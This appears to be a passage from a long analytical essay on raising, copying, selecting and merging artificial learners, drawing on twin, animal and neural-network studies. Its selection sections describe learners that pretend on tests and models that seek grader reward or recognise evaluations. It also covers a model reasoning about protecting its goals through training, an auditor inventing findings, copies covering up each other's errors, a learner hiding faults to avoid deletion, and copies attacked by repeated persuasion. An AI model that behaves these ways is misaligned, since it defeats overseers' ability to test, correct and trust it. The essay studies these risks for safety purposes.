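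Nobody knows where most of the non-shared part comes from. *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2024) reviews thirty years of attempts to find out. Measurable events, including differences in how parents treat their children, explain only 1% to 2% of the variance in psychological problems. One study interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had had major depression, and just one pair attributed the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident. Plomin suspects that much of the non-shared part comes from random noise in the body's development or from how each twin happens to perceive the same experiences. If artificial learners resemble children in this way, a caregiver could treat two copies equally and still find that one had grown up more honest than the other, without ever discovering why.

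Parents can still matter. Twin studies compare families within the ordinary range, and Plomin points out that they describe the causes of existing differences, not what a new kind of treatment could achieve. The Romanian orphanages show what happens well outside that range. Some attitudes also seem to pass from parents to children through upbringing. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* finds this for authoritarian attitudes, but not for a preference for social hierarchy.

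### Identical mice and cloned fish

Researchers can control the experience of animals more closely than that of twins, who choose their own friends and hobbies. For *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (2013), Julia Freund and co-authors put 40 inbred mice in one large enclosure and tracked their movements. As the mice got older, they differed more and more from each other in how they explored. Those that covered more ground also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, and according to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, differences in roaming explained 20% of the differences in this growth.

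A later study, *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, suggests that small differences reinforce themselves. A mouse that happens to explore slightly more has more experiences, which change its brain and, in turn, how it explores. A learner that chose its own activities might diverge from its copies in the same way. If one copy happened to ask a caregiver about her family and got a warm reply, it might start asking more personal questions.

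The mice could also have influenced one another. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) addressed this using the Amazon molly, a fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. The researchers separated some of the fish at birth, kept them in matching compartments for seven weeks, and then filmed each one four times. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in how far the fish swam. Fish that had spent their first one or four weeks with others differed from each other about as much.

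In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tracked 107 cloned mollies for their first four weeks, some of them in water that carried the scent of a predator. Those fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter, but they differed from one another as much as the fish raised without the scent. Which mother a fish had was the biggest influence on swimming speed, accounting for 66% of the variance even though the mothers were clones too. Gallagher and colleagues think mothers may pass on hidden differences, for example in hormones or nourishment.

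*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* also concludes that these fish are born unique. Developers, however, can start every copy of an artificial learner from exactly the same numbers. Separately raised copies might therefore turn out more alike than cloned fish, though experiments on neural networks give some reason to doubt it.

### Networks that differ only by chance

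Developers usually train a network with a random seed, a number that sets things like the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained the language model BERT a hundred times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. On ordinary test questions, all hundred versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On harder questions, such as whether a doctor visiting a lawyer means that the lawyer visited the doctor, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and co-authors found similar results in several other kinds of system and called the problem underspecification, meaning that many rules fit the training data and the one a network learns depends on chance.

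A speech recognition model in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) behaves the same way. Six versions with different seeds had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on a familiar kind of recording, but up to 8.57 points apart on an unfamiliar kind. The version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the unfamiliar ones.

An upbringing also leaves much about a learner's values undetermined. Suppose ten learners all admit their mistakes to a patient caregiver. One may have learned that honesty matters, and another that this caregiver never gets angry. Nobody would notice the difference until the learners met someone who does get angry.

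Recent studies have looked at traits closer to values. Some language models become malicious in many ways after developers train them on something narrow, such as insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, gave twelve open models this training with two different seeds. Two models became broadly misaligned both times, and three did so only once. Chance may matter less than this suggests, because a model counted as misaligned only if its result was statistically significant. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 0.99 points worse than a comparison model on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, but only the second result was significant.

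Chance seems to affect the size of such side effects more than their direction. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training meant to change a model's style also made it give more stereotyped answers, with increases of 0.57, 0.66 and 1.24 percentage points across three seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that models' cognitive biases differed moderately between seeds but showed a consistent pattern when averaged across seeds.

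*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing early and late forks. It examines which prompts get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The study took 75 models, three trained on each of 25 collections of text, and made two versions of each by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. Two versions of the same original model were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models trained separately on the same text, the correlation was 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text.

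Chang and colleagues also repeated one model's original training twice, from the same starting weights and with the same text in the same order. The two new models were barely more alike than models with different seeds. The only difference between the runs was tiny variations in how graphics chips carry out the same calculation. Developers can prevent these variations if they accept slower training, but they can't make a caregiver treat a thousand learners in exactly the same way.

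The text did affect how often a model failed, accounting for 49% of the variance in failure rates, compared with 32% for the original training run and 19% for the order of the safety training. By analogy, a good curriculum might reduce the number of faults a learner had, while which faults it had still depended on chance. Developers would then have to search each separately raised learner for its own faults.

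More capable learners might differ less. Chang and colleagues' models had at most a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models' predictions of the next word during training. Models with different seeds became more alike, then sharply less alike, then slowly more alike again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smaller ones never did. But models that predict the same text share a target, and ten childhoods may not provide one for questions such as when a kind lie is acceptable.

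### What happens after a late fork?

The correlation of 0.984 suggests that chance changes copies little if they fork late and then have the same further training. But copies at work won't have the same training. In the hospital, one copy may learn to break bad news gently. In the shipping office, another may learn that customers stop complaining if it tells them their parcel is on its way.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far different experience can push copies apart. The researchers trained versions of one model on answers to American opinion surveys, mixing typical Democratic and Republican answers in different proportions. On questions where the model gave either party's typical answer, it chose the Democratic one 26% of the time when 40% of the training answers were Democratic, and 72% of the time when 60% were, so a 20-point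 difference in training led to a 46-point difference in the model's answers. The effect was smaller on questions that the training hadn't covered, and the models exaggerated the difference in training much less when they reasoned before answering.

More training could bring copies back together, depending on the method. Liu and colleagues found that when models simply imitated a balanced set of answers, even the most partisan ones returned to the middle. When the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers instead, a balanced set left them close to where they had started. Models that ended up with the same opinions also differed in stability. Further changes to a model's weights altered its answers more easily if later training had cancelled or reversed its early leaning than if it had kept the same leaning throughout. Two copies that give the same answers on a test could therefore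 react differently to the same later experience.

Even with fixed weights, a model can drift during a conversation. In 2024 Kenneth Li and co-authors found that within eight rounds of conversation, chatbots began to lose the character their instructions had given them. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and co-authors identified a pattern of activity inside several language models that shows how closely each is keeping to its usual helpful character. Conversations about the model's own nature, or with emotionally vulnerable people, tended to move it away from that character, and it sometimes behaved strangely or harmfully. Keeping the activity within its normal range made the behaviour more stable.

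This kind of drift ends with the conversation unless the model stores something from it. Shomik Jain and co-authors collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and reported in 2025 that models tended to agree more with users they had information about, especially when they had a stored profile. If a divorcing couple each used a copy of the same assistant, the copies could start out identical and within a month each be siding with its own user.

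Developers may be able to measure lasting drift by examining a copy's internal activity. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) identified patterns of activity in language models that correspond to traits such as flattery, and showed that shifts in these patterns during further training matched changes in the models' behavior. Developers could compare these patterns in each working copy and the saved original, and recall any copy that had drifted too far. Because a brain-like learner would never stop learning, they would probably need to check its copies often.

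### Same values, separate interests

Copies can have identical values and still come into conflict. If a learner wants the accounts to be honest, ten thousand copies of it share that goal, and each can be pleased when another achieves it. But if the learner wants Maria, the caregiver who raised it, to think well of it, each copy wants her good opinion for itself, and she has hardly any time for each of them.

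Philosophers call a goal indexical if what it refers to depends on who holds it, as "I want to be safe" does. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that AIs whose goals are not indexical can be copied to produce a population with identical motives. Byrnes's Approval Reward makes the learner care what people think of it in particular, which is an indexical goal, so copies could compete with each other for approval. Sympathy Reward, which responds to how other people feel, gives them less to compete for.

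Much thinking about copies concerns brain emulations, hypothetical computer models of particular human brains. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects clan members to trust each other more than identical twins do today, but also expects clans to avoid situations in which members would argue or compete. Developers could avoid similar situations by giving each copy of an artificial learner its own colleagues and people to please.

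Too much loyalty between copies would also be a problem. If a copy in the accounts office hid an error, the copy auditing the books might cover for it, and people would lose the check they thought they had. Developers want copies that share a commitment to honesty and will report each other. They could test for this before the fork by telling the learner that another copy has hidden an error and seeing what it does.

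### Replacing each copy before it changes

Copies can't drift far if none of them runs for long. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a scheme based on this. Its operators would save an emulation in a good state, test its loyalties exhaustively, and run as many copies as they needed. After a short period of work, each copy would give way to a fresh one from the same saved state, before its values had time to change. (He would also use copies for experiments in education, which belong with the problems of selection in the next section.)

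Shulman calls a group of emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He warns that copies that never waver could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. They might enforce a liberal constitution or keep a tyranny in power permanently.

Chatbots without stored memories already start fresh like this in every conversation. But a brain-like AGI would be valuable largely because it could learn a job over several years, which nobody expects a chatbot to do.

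In a blog post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson argues that copies which adapt to different tasks may be hard to combine afterwards, so a system that allows only brief copies of one emulation would innovate much less. The emulation with the best average performance across many tasks may also be much worse at each one than a specialist. He doubts that anyone can easily separate a mind's values from the rest of it, which would make differences in values hard to find and remove. He also thinks most of the benefits of cooperation are easier to get through contracts, property rights and trade, which people already use with strangers whose values they don't share. Copies could even agree to the terms of their lives before they are made.

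Hanson concedes that if employers train one emulation intensively and copy it for many different jobs, the copies will find it easier to agree on values and will cooperate somewhat better. But he sees no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation.

If a copy of a brain-like learner needs three months to learn how a hospital ward works, and its developers replace it with a fresh copy every week, no copy will ever learn. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what the job requires. But those three months may also have taught the copy to keep quiet about a senior doctor's mistakes, and the saved state would preserve that too. The developers would have to test every new state for every job before relying on it.

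The scheme also needs copies that don't mind being replaced. A learner raised to value lasting relationships might mind a good deal, and so might a patient who had grown fond of it.

### Ten bad learners or a small chance of a thousand

Suppose any upbringing has a 1% chance of producing a bad learner, and developers want a thousand learners. If they raise them all separately, ten will be bad on average, and the chance that none will be is 0.99^1000, or roughly one in 23,000. If they raise one and copy it, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that all thousand are good and a 1% chance that all are bad. They could also raise ten learners and make a hundred copies of each.

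| Separate childhoods | Learners from each | Chance of any bad learners | Chance that at least half are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | About 1 in 40 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | Over 99.99% | Practically zero |

Whether a shared childhood or separate ones are safer depends on how many bad learners it takes to do serious harm. If just one could release a deadly virus, a shared childhood is far safer, because a thousand separate ones would almost certainly produce at least one learner willing to do it. If a disaster would take hundreds of them acting together, separate childhoods are safer, because the good learners would vastly outnumber the bad ones and could report them. If each childhood has a 1% chance of going wrong, separate childhoods become safer once a disaster takes at least 19 bad learners. The chance that a thousand separate childhoods produce at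 least 18 is about 1.4%, which is higher than the 1% risk from a shared childhood, and the chance of at least 19 is about 0.7%, which is lower.

Ten childhoods look like a good compromise for many purposes. At $45 an hour and the middle figure for total caregiving hours, they would cost about $7.7 million, a hundredth of what a thousand would cost.

The table assumes that separate upbringings go wrong independently, which is too optimistic. The learners would have the same innate drives, and probably the same curriculum and some of the same caregivers. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from a flaw in the drives that would spoil any learner. Then there is a 0.5% chance that all thousand learners are bad, however many separate childhoods the developers provide. Extra childhoods protect only against accidents of upbringing, so protecting against a flaw in the drives would require a different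 design.

Identical copies are also easier to attack. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on one copy to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use it on the entire clan. A thief with a copy of Maria's learner could restart it until he found a story that persuaded it to hand over money, and that story would probably work on the other 9,999. Separate childhoods offer some protection. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the method that worked best against one model was also the best against another version of the same original 67% of the time, but only 27% of the time against a separately trained model.

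The likeness between copies helps the developers as well as the thief, because developers can look for a fault in one copy and correct it in all of them. By restarting a single learner sixty times, they can learn about all thousand copies, at least on the day the copies are made. They would need 60,000 restarts to test a thousand separately raised learners as thoroughly.

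## What goes wrong if many learners are raised and the best is kept?

Learners raised separately would turn out differently, partly by chance, so a developer could raise a hundred and keep the best, which no parent can do. Raising many also seems to make an upbringing much less risky, because most of the attempts could fail without doing any harm.

### The case for selection

Shulman describes an ambitious version of this for brain emulations, in which researchers would educate thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. They would delete the rest to free the hardware. Copying would let them try different methods on the same learner, which teachers can't do with a child. The researchers could also alter the emulation's software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic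 changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill and a few to improve it, so the scheme depends on discarding failures. He recommends careful selection and testing for character as well as skill, to steer early emulations toward benevolence.

In Chiang's novella, Blue Gamma does something similar before its digients go on sale. The company breeds them for teachability and a temperament that won't frustrate customers, and tries to reduce their urge to dominate one another. The digients love attention and compete for it, usually harmlessly. When one seems particularly resentful of the others or of Ana, she flags it, and the company leaves its genome out of the next generation. But Ana can flag only the resentment she sees, so a digient that resented her without showing it would stay in the breeding programme.

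### The winner is partly lucky

Suppose developers raise 100 learners, test each one's honesty, and scale the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top score will be about 2.5 on average.

That learner probably isn't 2.5 standard deviations more honest than average, because the test also picks up luck and irrelevant skills. If honesty follows a bell curve too, and its correlation with the test is r, then on average:

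real gain = r × winning score

With a correlation of 0.5, which would be good for a test of character, the real gain is 1.25 standard deviations. That is still better than picking at random, which would gain the developers nothing. But they will think the winner is twice as far above average as it is, and about 8% of the time it will be less honest than the average learner they rejected.

Choosing among restarts of a single learner is much worse. The restarts begin with the same dispositions, so r is close to zero, and a developer who keeps the one that owned up is selecting mostly on chance.

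Raising more learners helps less and less. The best of 10,000 would score about 3.9 on average, for a real gain of 1.9. At $45 an hour and the middle figure for caregiving hours, the extra 9,900 childhoods would cost about $7.6 billion. The developers could get almost the same gain from the original 100 learners by giving each of them four tests instead of one and averaging the results, which would have a correlation of 0.76 with honesty. This assumes that each test is as good as the first and that the tests' errors are unrelated.

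### Learners that only act well

A more serious problem than the random errors described so far is a pretender, a learner that scores well because it is trying to score well. A pretender might outscore honest learners, because an honest learner sometimes loses marks for its honesty, such as when it admits an error the examiner missed.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 learners are pretenders, and that they score 2 standard deviations higher on average than the others. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. The developers consider only learners that score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the other learners' average. About 31% of the pretenders pass, which is 31 learners, along with 0.62% of the 9,900 others, which is 61. Pretenders therefore make up about a third of the learners that pass, though they are only 1% of all learners.

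In general, let p be the share of pretenders, a their average advantage, b the pass mark, and Q(x) the fraction of a standard bell curve above x. Then:

share of pretenders among those that pass = pQ(b − a) / [pQ(b − a) + (1 − p)Q(b)]

Raising the pass mark increases the share of pretenders among those that pass, to about three-quarters at a mark of 3.5. If the developers always keep the top scorer, adding more candidates also makes the one they keep more likely to be a pretender.

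| Learners raised | Average top score without pretenders | Average real gain without pretenders (r = 0.5) | Chance that the top scorer is a pretender, if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 90% |

Raising a single learner would carry a 1% risk of getting a pretender, but raising 10,000 and keeping the best would make getting one almost certain.

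The size of the problem depends heavily on the invented figure of 1%. If only one learner in 10,000 were a pretender, pretenders would make up about 0.5% of those scoring above 2.5. Good innate drives and a good upbringing therefore improve the average learner and also let developers place more trust in the top scores.

More tests don't always help. If pretenders can spot all four tests in the earlier example, averaging the scores raises the pretenders' share of passing learners from a third to 53%. Averaging cancels out luck, but not the pretenders' advantage, which is the same on every test.

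A test that pretenders don't recognise is far more useful. If 90% of the honest learners and 20% of the pretenders passed it, about 55 honest learners and six pretenders would get through both tests, and the share of pretenders would fall to 10%. Examining a learner's internal activity could have the same effect, if researchers knew what pretence looked like inside a network.

Developers could also pick at random from all the learners that scored above 1. About 5% of their choices would be pretenders, and the honest ones would still be about 0.8 standard deviations better than average. Compared with keeping the best of 100, this would sacrifice roughly a third of the possible gain but carry less than a fifth of the risk.

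### When the test becomes the target

Shulman's researchers would repeat the process every generation. If the copies of a pretender stay pretenders and the pass mark remains 2.5 standard deviations above the honest average, each round multiplies the ratio of pretenders to honest learners by 50, because a pretender is 50 times as likely to pass. Pretenders go from 1% of the learners to 33% after one round and 96% after two. Gentler selection has the same effect more slowly. If the developers keep everyone who scores above the honest average, each round roughly doubles the ratio, and pretenders make up 89% of the learners after ten rounds.

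The same thing can happen to teaching methods. Suppose one caregiver happens to spend her evenings on conversations like those in the honesty test. Her learners score well, so in the next round every caregiver uses her methods. Later the developers find that learners score even higher if someone tells them what examiners like to hear. Nobody has cheated, and each change has improved the scores, but an upbringing that was once shaped by other considerations is now designed to pass the test. A measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law.

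A hidden test becomes less effective in the same way. If the developers build the next generation from the survivors, which include the six pretenders the test missed, the pretenders in that generation will pass much more often than 20% of the time.

Selection also reduces variety. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argues that strong competition on a proxy favours whatever best maximises the proxy and removes the variation that long-term adaptation needs. Tan is writing about things like pop culture, universities and cities, but a developer who kept only top scorers would have a similar problem. A learner that lost marks for admitting an error nobody had noticed may be the one the developers need once they realise that the test was wrong, and they could bring it back only if they had saved it.

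### What training already favours

Nobody has bred generations of brain-like learners, but reinforcement learning already selects among a model's answers, favouring those that a grader (often another program) scores highly.

The mathematics is the same for selecting answers as for selecting whole learners. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation George Price published in 1970 for biological evolution also describes how a trait spreads during training. Let s be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω how many times more likely the answer is after a training step than before it. The average level of the trait then changes by:

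ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if the answers that become more common tend to show the trait, even if the trait isn't what earned the reward. The second term covers changes in the trait within each answer. It is zero for any trait that can be read off the answer itself, since a flattering answer stays flattering however the model changes. For a population of learners, ω would depend on how many copies developers made of each one, and the second term would be the average effect of the next round of education on those copies. That education could therefore work against the selection or add to it.

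Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question included a user's suggested answer, but the model was rewarded only for answering correctly. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, because agreeing had often led to the right answer. In a separate simulation, a trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. Similarly, a developer who started with no pretenders could not select one until an upbringing produced it.

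Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to help researchers find the pressure behind a bad trait and remove it. For an upbringing, this would mean asking which lessons had rewarded pretending.

### Learning to please the grader

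One trait that training might spread is a concern with the grader itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking. A reward-hacking model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, while a reward-seeking model works out what would score well and does it, which can lead to good behaviour. For instance, it may decide not to cheat on a programming task because the grader would probably notice. An examiner who looks only at the finished program can't tell this model from an honest one.

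Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

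An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more inclined to follow the grader's taste over that of users or the company in trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Its preferences between users, the company and the law changed comparatively little.

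If developers had tested that late version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, they would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might well have selected that version.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Whether reinforcement learning produces a grader-pleaser seems to depend on the model or the details of its training, and nobody yet knows which details matter.

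*Physics of RL* suggests that variety may be one of them. In its mathematical model, a network can succeed in each training environment either by learning habits specific to that environment or by working out what the grader rewards. The second approach may help in every environment, so as the number of environments rises, it can become dominant even if the network rarely used it at first. The result depends on untested assumptions, chiefly that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills do. The post warns against taking the details too seriously. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with pleasing graders.

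Honesty might carry over in the same way. A learner with forty caregivers and a thousand kinds of lesson could discover that telling the truth works with nearly everyone, or that working out what each person wants to hear works slightly better. The upbringing would favour whichever habit the caregivers responded to better, and they would mostly not realise they were choosing.

### Learners that recognise a test

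A pretender needs to know when it is being judged, and some existing models try to guess. Højmark and colleagues describe models that noticed a conflict between a grader's wishes and a user's, concluded that they were being tested, and chose the answer they thought was expected. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the question.

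Some models also consider what training will do to them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that a model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. A model with worse goals could protect them with the same reasoning.

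Developers can use other AI systems as examiners, but an examiner can also learn to pursue a high score instead of accurate findings. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half of the training cases had no hidden behaviours. Without such cases, an auditor has little incentive to learn to recognise a model that has nothing hidden.

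### Can hidden evidence still help?

Selection still has some use despite these problems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why several very different motives could do equally well in training. A model might be motivated by the reward itself, or by something else, such as power years from now, and treat a high score as the way to get it. Or it might have a mix of habits that happen to produce a high score. A model motivated only to do what its developers intended can score lower than all of these if the grader sometimes rewards the wrong thing.

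The same analysis gives some reason for hope, because developers also check models in ways that don't affect the training score, and these checks may reveal a motive that does best in training. For example, developers could make a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward would accept, even though it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency out of it. But a model that wanted influence later would refuse to avoid being detected, so this check misses the most dangerous pretenders.

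Training for good traits in some situations can also improve behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits, and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered. The improvements persisted under pressure. A learner that only tried to please its graders might also have improved on many of those tests, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection always produces pretence. If honest behaviour is easy to learn and the tests nearly always reward it, a learner may have little reason to learn anything more complicated.

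How developers use the hidden evidence matters as much as how well they hide it. Suppose five learners in a hundred fail a hidden test. The developers could discard those five and keep the best of the others, but they would then be selecting for learners that pass. They could instead treat the failures as a sign that the upbringing is flawed, change it, and raise a new group to check with a different hidden test. They would still be selecting, because they would keep whichever upbringing passes, but changing the upbringing ten times creates far less selection pressure than picking the best of 10,000 learners. This approach is slower and more expensive, though, and a company that has just raised a hundred learners will find it hard to accept that all of them are suspect when 95 have passed.

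Evidence from ordinary life may be the hardest to fake. A caregiver who has known a learner for years has seen it bored and has seen it lose an argument. Her opinion will be biased, but it draws on thousands of occasions that no examiner designed. If developers start to choose learners by their caregivers' opinions, though, the learners will have a reason to charm their caregivers.

### What happens to the other ninety-nine?

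Selection leaves developers with learners they don't want. In Shulman's scheme, they delete these learners. Whether that harms the learners depends partly on whether they are conscious or have interests of their own. If neither is true, deleting one is no worse than deleting a document. Bostrom and Shulman think that once AIs meet the threshold for moral status, their creators have a duty to consider their welfare, though it isn't obvious whether any near-term AI is conscious.

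Even if the learners are conscious, some philosophers would say deleting a copy needn't be a death. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is a continuing chain of memories, intentions and character, which could perhaps run through a copy. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. On some views of this kind, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's save is no worse than forgetting a party by the next morning.

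That argument is much weaker for learners that have each had their own childhood than for copies that have been apart for a day. If 100 learners fork before their upbringing begins and each lives through twenty years, the one that is kept shares almost none of the others' memories. Deleting the other 99 would destroy 1,980 years of experience that exists nowhere else, along with any friendships and plans they had formed. Someone who thinks death is bad because it takes away a future could object more simply that each of the 99 could have gone on living.

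A defender of deletion might reply that these learners would never have existed without the selection scheme, and that a good life with a painless end is better than none, as many people say about farm animals. Developers could also design learners that don't mind being deleted, or ask for their consent beforehand. Shulman compares such a learner to a soldier who would die for her country, and would do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her work. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard when the creator has engineered it, so such a learner's agreement wouldn't settle whether deleting it is fair.

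They suggest preserving copies of early AIs that people restrict for safety, so that the AIs can be compensated later, when doing so is safer. Developers could do the same for rejected learners. If each took up 100 gigabytes, the higher of Byrnes's limits for what a brain stores, keeping all 99 would cost about $2,400 a year at two cents per gigabyte a month, which is trivial next to the cost of raising them. But a stored learner experiences no more than a deleted one, so storage helps only if somebody eventually restarts the learner. Storage is also risky, because some of the 99 would have been rejected as dangerous, and a thief could restart them.

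Keeping the rejected learners may also make learners more honest in tests. A learner that knows low scorers face deletion has a strong reason to hide its faults, even if it would otherwise have admitted them. If it trusts its developers to keep it and perhaps help it, it has much less to lose by admitting that it once hid an error in the accounts.

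## Can separately raised copies be merged into one?

Developers might try to combine the copies instead of keeping one and deleting or storing the rest. Byrnes suggests a modest version, in which ten copies each talk to a different person for an hour and the developers then merge the resulting changes in their connections. He thinks this might teach the learner almost as much as ten conversations in a row, especially if they covered different topics. The fastest upbringings calculated earlier depend on something like this working, which Byrnes only presumes. Nobody can test it on a brain-like learner yet, but researchers have been merging ordinary neural networks for years.

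### Averaging the weights

The simplest method is to average each weight across the copies. Let w₀ be the weights at the fork, n the number of copies, and Δ₁ to Δₙ the changes in each copy's weights since then. The result is:

merged weights = w₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

In a toy model where the strength of a disposition changes linearly with the weights, averaging the weights of several copies keeps what they all learned and shrinks what only one of them learned. If one of ten copies learns to check its sums twice, which raises its carefulness by 10 points, and the other nine don't change, the merged learner gains 1 point. If all ten copies learn the same lesson, it gains the full 10.

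Averaging is a problem for Byrnes's ten topics because it would shrink each lesson to a tenth of its strength. The developers could instead add the changes together, which in the toy model keeps every separate lesson at full strength. But a lesson that all ten copies learned would then count ten times. Suppose each copy learns to apologise more readily. A learner that had the ten conversations in a row would pick this up in the first and have little left to learn from the other nine. Ten copies would each learn it from scratch, so adding up their changes might produce a learner that apologises even when it has done nothing wrong.

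Real networks don't behave like the toy model, partly because the weights depend on one another. A unit may respond only when its input is strong enough, so a tenth of a change can have no effect. Two copies may also store the same lesson in different places. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. If two networks each developed a unit that responds to a caregiver's distress, it could be the twelfth unit in one and the four-hundredth in the other. Averaging the two networks would then blend each of these units with an unrelated one. Matching up the units first helps, but merging is much easier when the networks started from the same trained model, because their units mostly keep the roles they already had.

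Song and Zheng also give a limit on the damage. If d is the distance between two networks' weights and K is a measure of how sharply the error can curve between them, then:

error of the average − average of the two errors ≤ (K/8)d²

Doubling the distance quadruples the worst case. The actual damage may be much smaller, and an average sometimes performs better than either network.

### The copies must not fork too early

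Two copies that start out identical can't always be merged after separate training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues took several untrained image networks, trained two copies of each on the same pictures in different random orders, and then blended the copies' weights. The separate copies worked well, but blending them raised the error to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, which read handwritten digits.

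Merging did work when the researchers trained a network for a while before copying it. Two small networks needed only 1.5% and 3% of their training before the split, and two larger ones needed 16% and 20%. The copies could then see the pictures in different orders and still be merged with no real loss. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, because every point on the straight line between the two sets of weights works about equally well. In the small networks, giving the copies a full course of training after the split made no difference, so the result depended on how early they separated.

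Learners that fork before their upbringing begins therefore probably couldn't be averaged. If the same percentages held for a twenty-year upbringing, which is a big assumption, the learner couldn't be forked until it was between four months and four years old. Frankle and colleagues' copies were also trained on the same pictures, and copies with different caregivers would have much less in common. Still, the result is a reason to give the learner a single early childhood with a few lasting caregivers and to copy it only afterwards.

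### Soups and task vectors

After 2019, researchers began to merge models that had been fine-tuned, or given a little extra training after their main training. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 72 versions of one image model with different settings. The best version scored 80.4% on a standard test, and a single model made by averaging all 72 scored 80.0%. On sketches and other unusual pictures, the averaged model did better, scoring 51.5% against the best version's 47.8%. They also tried a "greedy soup", which starts with the best version and adds each of the others only if the blend's score on a separate set of pictures doesn't fall. It scored 81.0% on the standard test and 50.8% on the unusual pictures.

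A developer who has raised a hundred copies that branched off late in training could therefore try averaging their weights into a "model soup" instead of keeping only the best one. But a greedy soup adds learners according to their test scores, so learners that merely act well would be among the first included.

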